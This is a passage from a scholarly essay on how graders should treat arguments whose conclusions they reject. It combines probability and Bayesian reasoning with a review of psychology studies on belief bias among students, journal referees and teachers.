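The same inequality also sets a minimum for how much a reader who doubts the conclusion must doubt the premises in total. If a valid argument has three premises and a reader gives its conclusion a 5% chance of being true, the conclusion's uncertainty is 0.95, so the premises' uncertainties must add up to at least 0.95. At least one premise must therefore have an uncertainty of 0.95/3 (about 0.32) or more.

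That minimum assumes that the premises never fail together, as when a detective is sure that exactly one of three witnesses lied but can't tell which. If the premises are independent, so that the truth of one doesn't affect the chances of the others, the minimum doubt is much higher. Three independent premises with a 68% chance each have about a 31% chance of all being true, which is far too high for a conclusion with a 5% chance. At least one of them must have a chance of 37% or less. The table gives both minimums for a conclusion with a 5% chance.

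| Number of premises | Least possible doubt about the most doubtful premise | Same, if the premises are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 48% | 78% |
| 3 | 32% | 63% |
| 5 | 19% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |

A grader can coherently say that each premise of a long argument is probably true and that the conclusion is almost certainly false. Edgington gives the extreme example of a lottery with a million tickets. For each ticket, it is nearly certain that it won't win, but together these claims entail that no ticket will win. A grader who rejects the conclusion of a ten-premise argument may honestly be unable to identify a bad premise.

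The inequality does not show which premise to doubt, and it does not support Moore over the sceptic. A reader who gives each of three premises a 95% chance has to give the conclusion at least 85%. If the same reader gives the conclusion 5%, they have to revise their confidence in the premises or in the conclusion. The calculation should use the reader's confidence after considering the argument. A grader who fixes the conclusion at 5% before reading, and then lowers their confidence in the premises until the numbers fit, has not considered the argument.

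### Evidence from outside the argument

Graders often know things about a conclusion that the essay does not mention. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much this knowledge should affect their opinion of the argument.

Suppose a grader reads an essay and thinks its argument has probability s of being sound. If the argument is unsound, its conclusion still has probability q of being true. The grader then gets evidence about the conclusion from another source. The likelihood ratio L of this evidence is its probability if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. When L is 1/9, the evidence is nine times as likely if the conclusion is false as if it is true.

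If the argument is sound, its conclusion is true, so the evidence gets the weight L. If the argument is unsound, its conclusion is true with chance q and false with chance 1 − q, so the evidence gets the average weight qL + (1 − q). Multiplying each weight by the prior chance of that case, and dividing the "sound" part by the total, gives:

P(sound, given the evidence) = sL / (sL + (1 − s)(qL + 1 − q))

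With s = q = 0.5 and L = 1/9, the chance that the argument is sound falls from 50% to about 17%. Counting essays gives the same answer. Of 36 essays, 18 have sound arguments, 9 have unsound arguments for true conclusions, and 9 have unsound arguments for false ones. Suppose a grader finds evidence against all 9 false conclusions and against one in nine of the 27 true ones. That adds 3 essays, 2 of them with sound arguments, so 2 of the 12 essays with evidence against their conclusions have sound arguments.

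The fall is smaller when the conclusion would probably be true even if the argument were unsound. If q is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the chance that the argument is sound falls only to 36%, because the evidence against the conclusion is more likely to be misleading. If q is 0, meaning that the conclusion is true only if this argument is sound, the chance falls to 10%.

Favourable evidence has a weaker effect. If L = 9, the evidence supports the conclusion as strongly as it previously opposed it, but the chance of soundness rises only from 50% to 64%. Even proof that the conclusion is true would raise it only to 67%, because unsound arguments can have true conclusions, whereas proof that the conclusion is false would reduce it to zero. Graders therefore have less reason to trust an argument because they agree with its conclusion than to distrust one because they disagree.

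The formula assumes that the evidence bears on the argument only through the conclusion, and that the grader has not already used that evidence. With s = q = 0.5, the grader starts out 75% confident in the conclusion, with 50% from cases where the argument is sound and 25% from cases where it is unsound but the conclusion is true anyway. A grader who disliked the conclusion from the start would have chosen a lower s, so applying L for the same dislike would count it twice.

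In philosophy it is hard to say what counts as outside evidence. Most of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey reject scepticism about the external world, and a grader might take that as evidence against it. But if they reject it because they share the grader's intuition about hands, their answers add little evidence beyond that intuition. They would add more if each philosopher had separately found a fault in the sceptic's premises.

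### Dismissing an argument and finding its flaw

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly compares two ways a prior belief can lead someone to reject an argument. Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*, is convinced that people do not have immortal souls, and Socrates argues that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a hidden flaw, and he looks no further. In the other, the same suspicion leads him to examine the argument so closely that he finds an equivocation, a word that changes meaning partway through.

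Kelly thinks the Cebes who finds the equivocation is entirely justified in rejecting the argument. His suspicion led him to look, but his reason for rejecting the argument is the flaw, which would be just as good a reason for someone who believed in immortal souls. Kelly calls the Cebes who stops early a Kripkean dogmatist, after a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. In the puzzle, if I am justified in believing something, I also seem justified in believing that any evidence against it is misleading, and so in ignoring all such evidence. Kelly endorses Gilbert Harman's answer that new evidence can remove my justification for the belief, and with it my justification for calling the evidence misleading.

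He also shows how badly the dogmatist's policy works. Suppose two equally reliable authorities disagree, and a dogmatist with no opinion consults both. The dogmatist will believe the first and dismiss the second. Similarly, a dogmatic grader with no view on free will could pass the first good essay in the pile and fail an equally good one on the other side. Bayes' rule avoids this because multiplying two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order.

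Kelly allows exceptions. Zeno argued in the fifth century BC that motion is impossible. Kelly thinks Zeno's contemporaries, who had all seen things move, were right to conclude that his arguments were flawed, although they almost certainly lacked the mathematics to say how. Philosophers often dispute whether an unpopular conclusion conflicts with anything so obvious. Opponents of eliminativism about consciousness, for example, tend to think that it does, and eliminativists reply that their opponents have misdescribed what is obvious.

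Kelly's defence of close reading covers what a person should believe, but grades are also used to compare essays. Suppose two essays contain the same three mistakes. A grader spends an hour on the essay she disagrees with and finds all three, then spends ten minutes on the essay she likes and finds none. Every mark she took off was for a real mistake, but the essays deserved equal marks and did not get them. Kelly treats how long to spend on an argument as a practical question, which may depend on whether the reader has a flight to catch. When someone is grading a pile of essays, the answer depends largely on fairness, because the grader owes each writer a similar effort.

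### The psychologists' debate about priors

Psychologists have had a similar argument about scientists, partly in response to Jonathan Koehler's 1993 finding that scientists rate studies more highly when they agree with the results. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, draws on Koehler to ask whether a rational judge would also show this agreement effect. For a Bayesian, a person's final confidence in a hypothesis depends on how likely they thought it beforehand (their prior) and how strongly the evidence favours it. Two scientists with different priors can therefore read the same study correctly and still disagree about the hypothesis, but this doesn't by itself justify rating the study differently, as Koehler's scientists did. MacCoun notes that much of the research on bias finds people misjudging the strength of the evidence itself, whatever their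 priors. He also cites Koehler's evidence that scientists endorse the norms of impartiality that an agreement effect seems to break.

MacCoun accepts one other kind of unequal treatment. Someone who has to make a yes-or-no decision needs a standard of proof, and the right standard depends on the cost of each kind of error:

standard = cost of wrongly accepting / (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

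If wrongly accepting a claim is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a judge should accept the claim only when it is at least 80% likely. This reasoning could justify a medical journal in asking for more evidence that a common vaccine is deadly than that it is safe. But as MacCoun points out, it can't justify calling the same method weaker when the result is unwelcome. It also offers little help in grading a philosophy essay, because giving a good mark to a defence of moral error theory doesn't commit anyone to acting on it.

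Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, apply the same mathematics to everyday arguments. They treat an argument's reasons as evidence for its claim and use the likelihood ratio to measure how informative those reasons are. This explains why two arguments with the same form can differ in strength. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a textbook fallacy. "This drug is safe, because the *Lancet* reported fifty studies that found no side effects" has the same form but is much more convincing, since fifty studies would probably have found side effects if there were any.

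On this account, a reader's final conviction is a poor measure of an argument's strength. Suppose an argument has a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who gave the claim a 40% chance beforehand should end at 67%, and a reader who gave it 5% should end at 14%. If they graded the argument by how convinced they were, one would give it 67 and the other 14, even though they agree about its strength.

Hahn and colleagues also include the reliability of the source, which an implausible conclusion can give a fair reason to doubt. Imagine a stranger who is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a bluffer who answers by tossing a coin. If the stranger asserts something that you thought had a 5% chance of being true, the probability that you are talking to the expert falls from 50% to 9%. A grader can reasonably use this to decide whether to trust a statistic they can't check. But they don't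 need to trust the source of an inference set out in full on the page, because they can check the inference themselves.

### Can the same argument be stronger for one reader than another?

MacCoun's rule is that people may differ in their priors but not in how strong they judge the evidence to be. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that rational people can differ in both. In one of its examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she becomes surer that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he becomes surer that Jones is better, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

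Jern and colleagues use this idea to reinterpret a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with opposite results about whether it deters crime, and each side became more confident in its view. Many psychologists have called this plainly irrational. Jern and colleagues describe how it could be rational if participants believed that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what experts expect.

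In their model, Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, but only a 20% chance that most experts think so. Each study has a 90% chance of reaching the true answer if the experts are right, but only a 50% chance if they are wrong, because their bias then cancels out the effect of the truth. Two studies therefore conflict 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% if they are wrong. Conflicting studies suggest to Alice that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks they probably disagree with her, this raises her confidence that the death penalty deters crime from 80% to about 88%. Bob starts with the opposite opinions, so the same studies lower his confidence from 20% to about 12%.

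Two people's beliefs cannot diverge in this way if they agree on how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and nothing else affects the evidence. They must disagree about some other factor, such as the colour of Smith's pieces. When Jern and colleagues tried random probabilities in the three simple structures that allow divergence, beliefs moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials. They claim only that the 1979 experiment cannot rule out that its participants reasoned this way.

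A philosophy grader can have background beliefs of this kind. Someone who thinks that intuitions about bizarre cases are unreliable will see little support in an argument that depends on such an intuition, while another grader may see a lot. That disagreement is fair as long as each grader applies their belief evenly. A grader who distrusts bizarre cases in an essay against eating meat should also distrust them in an essay defending it. If the grader wrote the belief down before grading, a second reader could easily check for evenness by looking for essays where it should have changed the mark and did not.

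Bayesian models can also make almost any judgment look rational if the person using them has enough freedom to choose the background beliefs. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress that optimal models are important in measuring bias. A researcher who compares graders with an ideal judge therefore has to decide in advance what that judge believes.

Cruz and colleagues made a comparison that requires fewer assumptions. They tested whether people's confidence in the conclusions of conditional ("if … then") arguments was coherent with their confidence in the premises, just as 90% and 80% confidence about Mary's and John's marks requires at least 70% confidence in the conclusion. For most of the arguments, people were coherent more often than chance would predict, whether or not the premises were believable. Some apparent belief bias may therefore be reasonable doubt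 about premises. But when people were incoherent, they were most often underconfident about arguments with unbelievable premises. They had less confidence in those conclusions than their own confidence in the premises required, which doubt about the premises cannot explain.

### Limits on marking down

These calculations don't justify a lower mark for validity. An implausible conclusion can still be a good reason to check the steps again. For example, one proof that 2 = 1 supposes that a = b and derives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). It then divides both sides by a − b to get a + b = b, and so 2 = 1. Since a − b is zero, the grader should deduct the mark for dividing by zero. If every step of an argument holds when the grader checks it again, the argument should get full marks for validity, and any remaining doubt should be about the premises.

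Clarity has even less to do with the conclusion, since a false claim can be clear. Answers to objections are easier to misjudge. A grader who rejects the conclusion will often finish the essay unpersuaded and feel that the writer has not dealt with the objections, but a reply can fully answer an objection and leave the reader with other doubts. The grader should judge whether the reply answers the objection as stated, and should expect the same number of replies from both sides, even though a writer with an unpopular thesis will usually face more objections than a few pages can answer.

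Even when a grader can fairly consider their opinion of the conclusion, including it in the grade can make the grade less useful. Suppose an editor wants to know whether to take an argument seriously, and she gives its conclusion a 5% chance. The argument has a likelihood ratio of 3, so reading it carefully would raise her estimate to 14%. She asks a colleague to grade it instead. The colleague also starts at 5%, ends at 14%, and gives the argument 14 out of 100. The editor could have predicted a low mark from the title, because the mark mostly reflects an opinion she already had.

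If she takes the mark as a measure of the argument's strength, the result is worse. A 14% chance means odds of 3 to 19. If she multiplies her own odds of 1 to 19 by that, her confidence drops to less than 1%. The argument should have nearly tripled her confidence, but she has cut it by more than four fifths because she has counted their shared doubt about the conclusion twice. She could have worked out the right answer if the colleague had reported a likelihood ratio of 3, or his prior along with his final opinion.

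The error grows when there are many arguments. Five independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, should raise a reader's confidence in a view from 5% to 93%. If graders mark down each of the five for its conclusion, people in the field may instead remember five failed attempts and treat the failures as a further reason to reject the view. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought this was the main fault of the people in their experiment. In a passage that MacCoun quotes, they accept that people may interpret evidence in light of their beliefs, but object to their then using that evidence to strengthen the same beliefs.

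### Why "sound" is the wrong standard for a test

Researchers who test graders by checking whether sound arguments for unpopular conclusions get low marks must assume that those conclusions are true, because a sound argument has a true conclusion. For example, a researcher who calls an argument for moral error theory sound is already claiming that nothing is right or wrong. A grader who disagrees will say the argument is unsound, and the two can settle who is right only by settling the philosophical question.

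Doulas reports in *Moore's Fourth Condition* that Moore, in lectures between 1928 and 1939, distinguished an unimportant sense of begging the question, using the conclusion as a premise, from an important one, not knowing a premise independently of knowing the conclusion. A researcher begs the question in something like the important sense if they can call the premises true only because they already accept the conclusion. A grader makes the same mistake in reverse by calling a premise false only because they reject the conclusion.

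A fair test can hold other things equal without settling whether the conclusions are true. The arguments should all be valid, with the same number of premises, equally good prose and equally good replies to objections. Their premises should be equally believable to people who rate them one at a time without knowing what conclusion they support. Kelly mentions another standard, used by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, that judges an argument by the effect it would have on an ideal audience with no opinion about its conclusion. Real readers with no opinion are hard to find for a question like whether tables exist, but people on both sides could at least agree about the effect on such an audience.

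Even when the premises are matched this way, a rational grader may rate them differently after seeing the conclusions. Suppose every premise in two three-premise arguments gets 90% when people rate it alone. Anyone who keeps those ratings must give each conclusion at least 70%. A grader who gives one of the conclusions 5% has to lower the ratings of some of its premises, and the inequality sets only the minimum total reduction. A gap between the overall marks would therefore show that the conclusion mattered, but not that the grader was biased. A gap in the marks for validity or clarity would be much harder to defend. Researchers should collect a separate mark for each quality and also ask graders how likely they think the conclusion is.

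The following table sorts common rubric items by whether the grader's opinion of the conclusion may affect the mark.

| Rubric item | May the conclusion affect it? | What the grader should judge |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | No | Whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are |
| Clarity and organisation | No | Whether a reader can tell what the writer is claiming and why |
| Fair account of opposing views | No | Whether an opponent would recognise their own position |
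| Answers to objections | No | Whether each reply deals with the objection as stated |
| Centrality of a critique | No | How much of the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Padding | No | How much of the text the argument could do without |
| Truth of the premises | Yes, given independent evidence against the conclusion | How likely each premise is, without counting the same doubt twice |
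| Claims the grader cannot check | Yes, as a reason to trust the writer less | How far to rely on the writer's word |
| Strength of support | Only through background beliefs that the grader can state and applies to both sides | How far the reasons should move a reader, wherever that reader starts |
| Soundness | Yes | Whether the argument is valid and all its premises are true |
| Final conviction | Yes | How likely the conclusion is, all things considered |

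## How people, teachers and reviewers rate arguments they disagree with

Few essays are syllogisms, and their reasons rarely prove the conclusion, so a grader usually has to judge how strongly the reasons support it. Psychologists use the term "prior belief effect" for the tendency to rate arguments or evidence as stronger when they agree with what one already believes.

### Searching for faults

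Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how this effect arises. They asked 112 undergraduates at the University of Michigan for their opinions on 45 statements, then picked seven issues that divided the students about evenly, including the death penalty, hitting children, and adoption by gay couples. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students rated 14 short arguments, one for each side of each issue, from 1 (very weak) to 7 (very strong). Each argument had a single premise. The argument for abolishing the death penalty was that innocent people might be sentenced to death, and the argument for keeping it was that an executed person will never commit another crime.

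Edwards and Smith told the students to judge how far the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they thought it was true, and reminded them that agreeing with a conclusion is different from finding the argument strong. On five of the seven issues, the students still rated arguments they disagreed with about half as high as those they agreed with. Arguments for the two sides averaged 3.53 and 3.57 across the whole group, so the gap did not arise because one side had better arguments. On the other two issues, random alcohol checks for drivers and the execution of murderers under 16, the students' opinions made no clear difference to their ratings. Edwards and Smith suggest that the students knew and cared less about these issues.

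The students also spent longer reading the arguments they disagreed with. Edwards and Smith explain both results with a four-step model. Suppose a student who supports the death penalty reads that innocent people might be executed.

1. Reading the argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind, including her support for the death penalty.
2. She notices that the conclusion conflicts with that belief, so she deliberately searches her memory for something to undermine the argument. If she had agreed with the conclusion, she would have skipped this search.
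3. The search turns up objections to the premise, such as that appeals catch most mistakes, and objections to the conclusion, such as that executions deter murder.
4. She combines these objections with whatever else she thinks about the argument, and rates it.

The third step could explain why the instructions had so little effect. Deterrence is irrelevant to whether the risk to innocent people is a good reason for abolition, but she is still thinking about it when she chooses a number.

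Two rival theories hold that people mostly remember things that support their own side, whichever argument they are reading. Both predict that people will come up with as much material for arguments they disagree with as for arguments they agree with. To test this, Edwards and Smith gave the students three minutes to write down whatever came to mind about one conclusion on each issue. The students wrote more about conclusions they rejected, clearly so on three issues, and most of what they wrote was objections. But they wrote these lists after rating the arguments and saw only the conclusion, so they may not have thought of all these objections while reading the arguments.

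In a second experiment, 85 students at Brown University, all with middling scores on a test of facts about the death penalty, rated one argument about it. Those who disagreed with the argument listed 5.2 thoughts on average, and those who agreed listed 3.5. Among students equally opposed to the argument, those with stronger feelings rated it lower, listed more objections and were more likely to repeat themselves. One student in the first experiment wrote that gay couples can provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then, as a separate point, that they can provide as much monitoring and financial support. A teacher who writes many criticisms on an essay may likewise be repeating the same one.

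Wanting a conclusion to be false can have a similar effect to believing it is false. Edwards and Smith describe an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda in which people read an argument that caffeine contributes to a disease and learned that only women get the disease. The women found the argument weaker than the men did, though presumably neither group knew much about the subject beforehand.

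Taber and Lodge report the same uneven scrutiny in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. People reading about affirmative action and gun control argued against the opposing side's arguments and accepted their own side's uncritically. MacCoun describes the effect as robust among people with extreme attitudes but hard to replicate among moderates. When Edwards and Smith looked at moderates separately, opinions and ratings were related in the expected direction for all 14 arguments, but the relationship was statistically significant for only four.

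### Separating quality from belief

Edwards and Smith made all their arguments moderately strong, so their results can't show how well the students could tell good arguments from bad ones. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West measured this ability in 1997 with their Argument Evaluation Test. Participants said how much they agreed with various claims, and later read conversations containing one-sentence arguments about those claims and rated the arguments' strength. Stanovich and West used eight philosophy experts' ratings of the same arguments as the measure of quality.

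They then used regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result when the others stay the same. For each participant, the equation has this form:

rating = a + b × (experts' rating) + c × (participant's prior belief)

Here a is how generously the participant rates arguments overall, b is how much their ratings rise with quality, and c is how much their ratings rise with their belief in the conclusion. Suppose somebody has a b of 0.6 and a c of 0.3. If the experts rate one argument two points higher than another, she will rate it 1.2 points higher. If she also believes its conclusion two points more firmly, she will add another 0.6. A person with a high b and a high c can tell good arguments from bad ones but still unfairly favors the side she agrees with.

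Participants with higher cognitive ability were better at judging the arguments independently of their beliefs. So were those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to consider evidence against one's own opinions, even after Stanovich and West controlled for ability. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) report in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* that, for the group as a whole, beliefs predicted the ratings more strongly than quality did. A weakness of the method is that the experts have opinions too. If most of them favoured one side of an issue and rated its arguments generously, participants who shared their politics would seem better judges.

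Newer experiments avoid this by using arguments written to differ in quality. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes three such experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann of University College London. Americans rated the truth of claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." and the quality of arguments about them. The good arguments offered statistics or causal explanations, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much. Asking for their beliefs after the ratings instead of before did not seem to change this.

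The third experiment included inconsistent arguments, in which some of the evidence supported the conclusion and some opposed it. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their own political leaning. This comes close to isolating the effect of the conclusion, because the same evidence can't be good support for both sides.

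The size of the effect is clearest in a related experiment with 112 Americans. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) reported it in a paper on memory for arguments. All the arguments were 75 words long, so length could not affect the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 6, people rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. Each step up the seven-point belief scale added 0.20 points, so moving from "extremely false" to "extremely true" added 1.2. On these figures, a reader would rate an inconsistent argument as highly as a good one if their belief in its conclusion was 3.4 steps higher.

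Claims that belief matters two or three times as much as quality need some care, because they compare the widest possible difference in belief with one particular difference in quality. Quality would have mattered more if the bad arguments had been gibberish, and belief would have mattered less if the participants had all been moderates.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues found no sign that belief in the conclusion changed how well people told good arguments from inconsistent ones. The gap between ratings of the two was about the same whether readers accepted or rejected the conclusion. In syllogism experiments, by contrast, acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments usually differ more when people reject the conclusion.

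Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also tested an explanation that is nearly the reverse of Edwards and Smith's. An argument that readers agree with may remind them of other points in its favour, which they then credit to the argument. If so, readers should later "remember" supporting statements that were never in the text. A surprise memory test did not show this consistently, and belief seemed to affect memory only when the test was difficult. The search for faults is therefore the better-supported explanation, although the two could work together. Graders may penalise conclusions they reject, reward conclusions they accept, or do both. To tell these effects apart, researchers need a neutral comparison, which one early study of journal referees happened to include.

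### Scientists and journal referees

In the first of two studies in his 1993 paper on the agreement effect, Jonathan Koehler gave 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences either weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then had them evaluate research of high or low quality. They rated research that agreed with their new beliefs more favourably, and the effect was larger when the beliefs were strong. Koehler had supplied the beliefs himself, so the students could not have been drawing on years of reading about the subject.

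Koehler's second study used scientists who already disagreed about extrasensory perception. Ersby (2013) reports in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* that Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied, and most of them evaluated an invented experiment in which one person tries to send information telepathically to another. The experiment was either well or badly designed, for example in how it randomised the trials and kept the sender and receiver apart, and it either found evidence for telepathy or did not. Both groups rated it higher when its results agreed with their beliefs.

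The effect was stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant, as Ersby points out, meaning that chance could produce one as large almost one time in ten. It is also weak evidence about sceptics in general, because it comes from 39 who chose to reply. Even so, the sceptics are often said to have been worse, and MacCoun calls the stronger effect among the "hard-nosed" sceptics intriguing. The evidence for the agreement effect itself is stronger because it appeared in both studies. Masnick and Zimmerman (2009), in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, also found it when 94 people predicted a study's outcome before reading about it. Those whose predictions came true rated the study's methods more highly.

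Koehler also found a larger effect on broad judgments, such as the quality of the methods, than on specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. A detailed rubric might therefore reduce the bias.

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested referees who thought they were doing real reviews. He invited 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a strongly behaviourist journal, to assess a short paper for a book, and 67 did so. The paper described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them lose interest once the rewards stop. Critics of behaviourism said it did, and behaviourists mostly denied it. Some referees saw a graph in which the rewarded children stayed the most interested. Others saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the rewarded children were the least interested. A third group received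 only the introduction and methods, and were told the rest would follow.

The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. The last column, calculated from Mahoney's published figures, shows the gap between the ratings for agreeing and disagreeing results, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual referees' ratings varied.

| Rating | Agreeing results | No results | Disagreeing results | Gap in standard deviations |
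|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | – | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The methods were identical in every version. A recommendation of about 3 meant acceptance after moderate revisions, while 1.8 fell between rejection and major revisions. Referees who saw no results, the neutral comparison group, recommended the paper about as strongly as those who saw agreeing results. On that measure, then, referees marked the paper down for disagreeing results but did not mark it up for agreeing ones. The group that saw no results gave the methods ratings between those of the other two groups.

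Mahoney also measured, by accident, how hard the referees looked for faults. He had overlooked an error in the paper, which said that eight children had been divided into groups of three. Of the 12 referees who saw results that agreed with their views, 3 pointed out the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw results that disagreed. Edwards and Smith's model would predict this difference. Because the error was real, the lenient referees were the ones who reviewed the paper badly.

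The study is small, though. With 12 referees in one group and 14 in the other, a gap of 0.8 standard deviations has a margin of error about as large, so the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large. Mahoney also inferred the referees' opinions from the journal they reviewed for, and had no comparison group of anti-behaviourists, so perhaps any psychologist would have found the results that went against behaviourism less convincing. Koehler's second study is less open to this objection because it had judges from both sides.

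Referees can also scrutinise papers unevenly when they have no prior belief about the topic. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. The reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave its methods lower scores. However, a preference for positive findings does not explain Mahoney's results well, because both of his graphs showed a clear effect, in opposite directions.

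Two more groups of referees in Mahoney's study received ambiguous data, with a discussion section that interpreted it either for or against behaviourism. The average recommendations were 0.5 when the discussion supported the referees' view and 1.4 when it opposed it, a difference that could be due to chance. The referees seem to have been judging the data, and the author's stated conclusion made no clear difference. The conclusion might matter more in a philosophy essay, which rarely contains data.

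Mahoney's referees agreed with one another much less than they expected. They predicted a reliability of about 0.7 for their ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The actual figure was 0.30 for recommendations and 0.03 for ratings of methods. When referees vary this much, a single rejection is very little evidence of bias.

### Teachers and political bias

An essay defending an unpopular view can lose marks because the grader rejects its thesis, or because the grader dislikes the kind of person who seems to have written it. Researchers can test for bias about the author by changing only the author's apparent identity, but to test for bias about the thesis, they have to change what the essay argues.

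Teachers' marks can depend on who they think the author is. In an experiment described by The Hechinger Report, teachers marked one of two versions of a child's writing sample. The child's brother was called Connor in one, to suggest that the child was white, and Dashawn in the other, to suggest that the child was black. About 35% of teachers rated the Connor version at or above second-grade level, compared with 30% for the Dashawn version. Ben Andrew Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* reports that journal reviewers can also be influenced by authorship. Reviewers for an orthopaedic journal were more likely to recommend a paper when they could see that its authors were distinguished.

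The most direct test of political bias in essay grading is Paul Musgrave and Mark Rom's *Fair and Balanced?* (2015). Teaching assistants at various institutions graded anonymous undergraduate essays with randomised signals of the writers' politics. Randomising the signals matters because in real classes, conservative and liberal students may choose different courses or write essays of different quality. Musgrave and Rom found much weaker evidence of bias than activists had claimed. However, their experiment tested for bias about the writer, and a teaching assistant who is fair to a student who seems conservative could still mark down an essay for arguing that taxation is theft.

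Studies of ordinary grades also find small differences. In *(Why) Liberal Faculty Don't Discriminate Against Conservative Students in Grading*, al-Gharbi discusses a study of more than 7,200 American undergraduates. After the researchers allowed for race, gender, social class and admission test scores, liberal students' grades were higher than conservative students' by less than 0.1 on a four-point scale. Inside Higher Ed reports on a study by Markus Kemmelmeier and two co-authors, who found no widespread relationship between students' politics and their grades, although liberal students seemed to get lower grades in some disciplines popular with conservatives.

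A small gap in overall grades between liberal and conservative students could hide a larger gap on political essays, because most coursework, such as a chemistry exam, doesn't reveal a student's politics. If political essays made up a tenth of a student's grade, a penalty of 0.8 points on those essays would lower the overall average by 0.08. But the gap could also have nothing to do with bias, since the two groups may differ in how hard they work or which courses they take.

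Professors' politics seem to be related to how they grade. Bar and Zussman, in *Partisan Grading*, matched nearly 60,000 grades at an elite American university with the professors' voter registrations. Republicans gave more extreme grades than Democrats. Of the grades Republicans gave, 8.0% were A+ and 6.2% were C− or lower, compared with 3.5% and 4.0% for Democrats. Republicans also gave black students lower grades relative to white students than Democrats did. Bar and Zussman stress that, without an unbiased standard for comparison, they can't tell whether either party's professors were discriminating. They had no information about what the students believed or argued, so their findings are weak evidence of how professors grade essays they disagree with.

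The table shows what each of the main studies can tell us.

| Study | Judges | What differed | Bias measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Smith | Students | Whether the judge shared the conclusion | Thesis | Opposed arguments got about half the rating on five of seven issues |
| Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues | American adults | How far the judge believed the conclusion | Thesis | 1.2 points out of a possible 5 |
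| Koehler, second study | Parapsychologists and sceptics | Results of the experiment | Results | Both camps favoured agreeing results |
| Mahoney | Journal referees | Results of the experiment | Results | 1.8 points out of 6 for methods, 1.4 for the recommendation |
| Musgrave and Rom | Teaching assistants | Signals of the writer's politics | Author | Little evidence of bias |
| Study discussed by al-Gharbi | College teachers | Students' politics | Author, without an experiment | Less than 0.1 on a four-point scale |

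### Why classrooms may show less bias

Belief shifted ratings by 24% of the scale among adults rating political arguments and by 23% among Mahoney's referees making recommendations, while the gap in college grades was under 3%. These comparisons are rough. The large effects all come from studies that varied the thesis or the results, while the small ones come from studies of the author's politics. This difference may explain some of the apparent fairness of classrooms.

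A simple experiment needs about 25 graders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, and about 1,600 in each group for a gap of 0.1. A study as small as Mahoney's can therefore detect only a large bias. If similar studies found nothing and went unpublished, the published ones will exaggerate the problem. A classroom experiment with a few hundred essays could easily miss a small penalty.

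There are also reasons to think teachers really are fairer to students than referees are to colleagues. According to al-Gharbi, teachers dislike grading and dread arguing about grades, so they tend to give higher marks than students deserve. They gain nothing from punishing a student who will soon leave and get a job elsewhere. A rival academic's published work, however, can change a field and cast doubt on the referee's own research. This fits Mahoney's study, where the contrary results threatened a method the referees used professionally.

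al-Gharbi adds that professors don't take disagreement with undergraduates very seriously, and put it down to youth and inexperience. That could make them more tolerant, but it could just as easily lower a grade. A professor who assumes that a student holds a view because she hasn't read enough may see gaps in her essay that he would overlook in one he agreed with.

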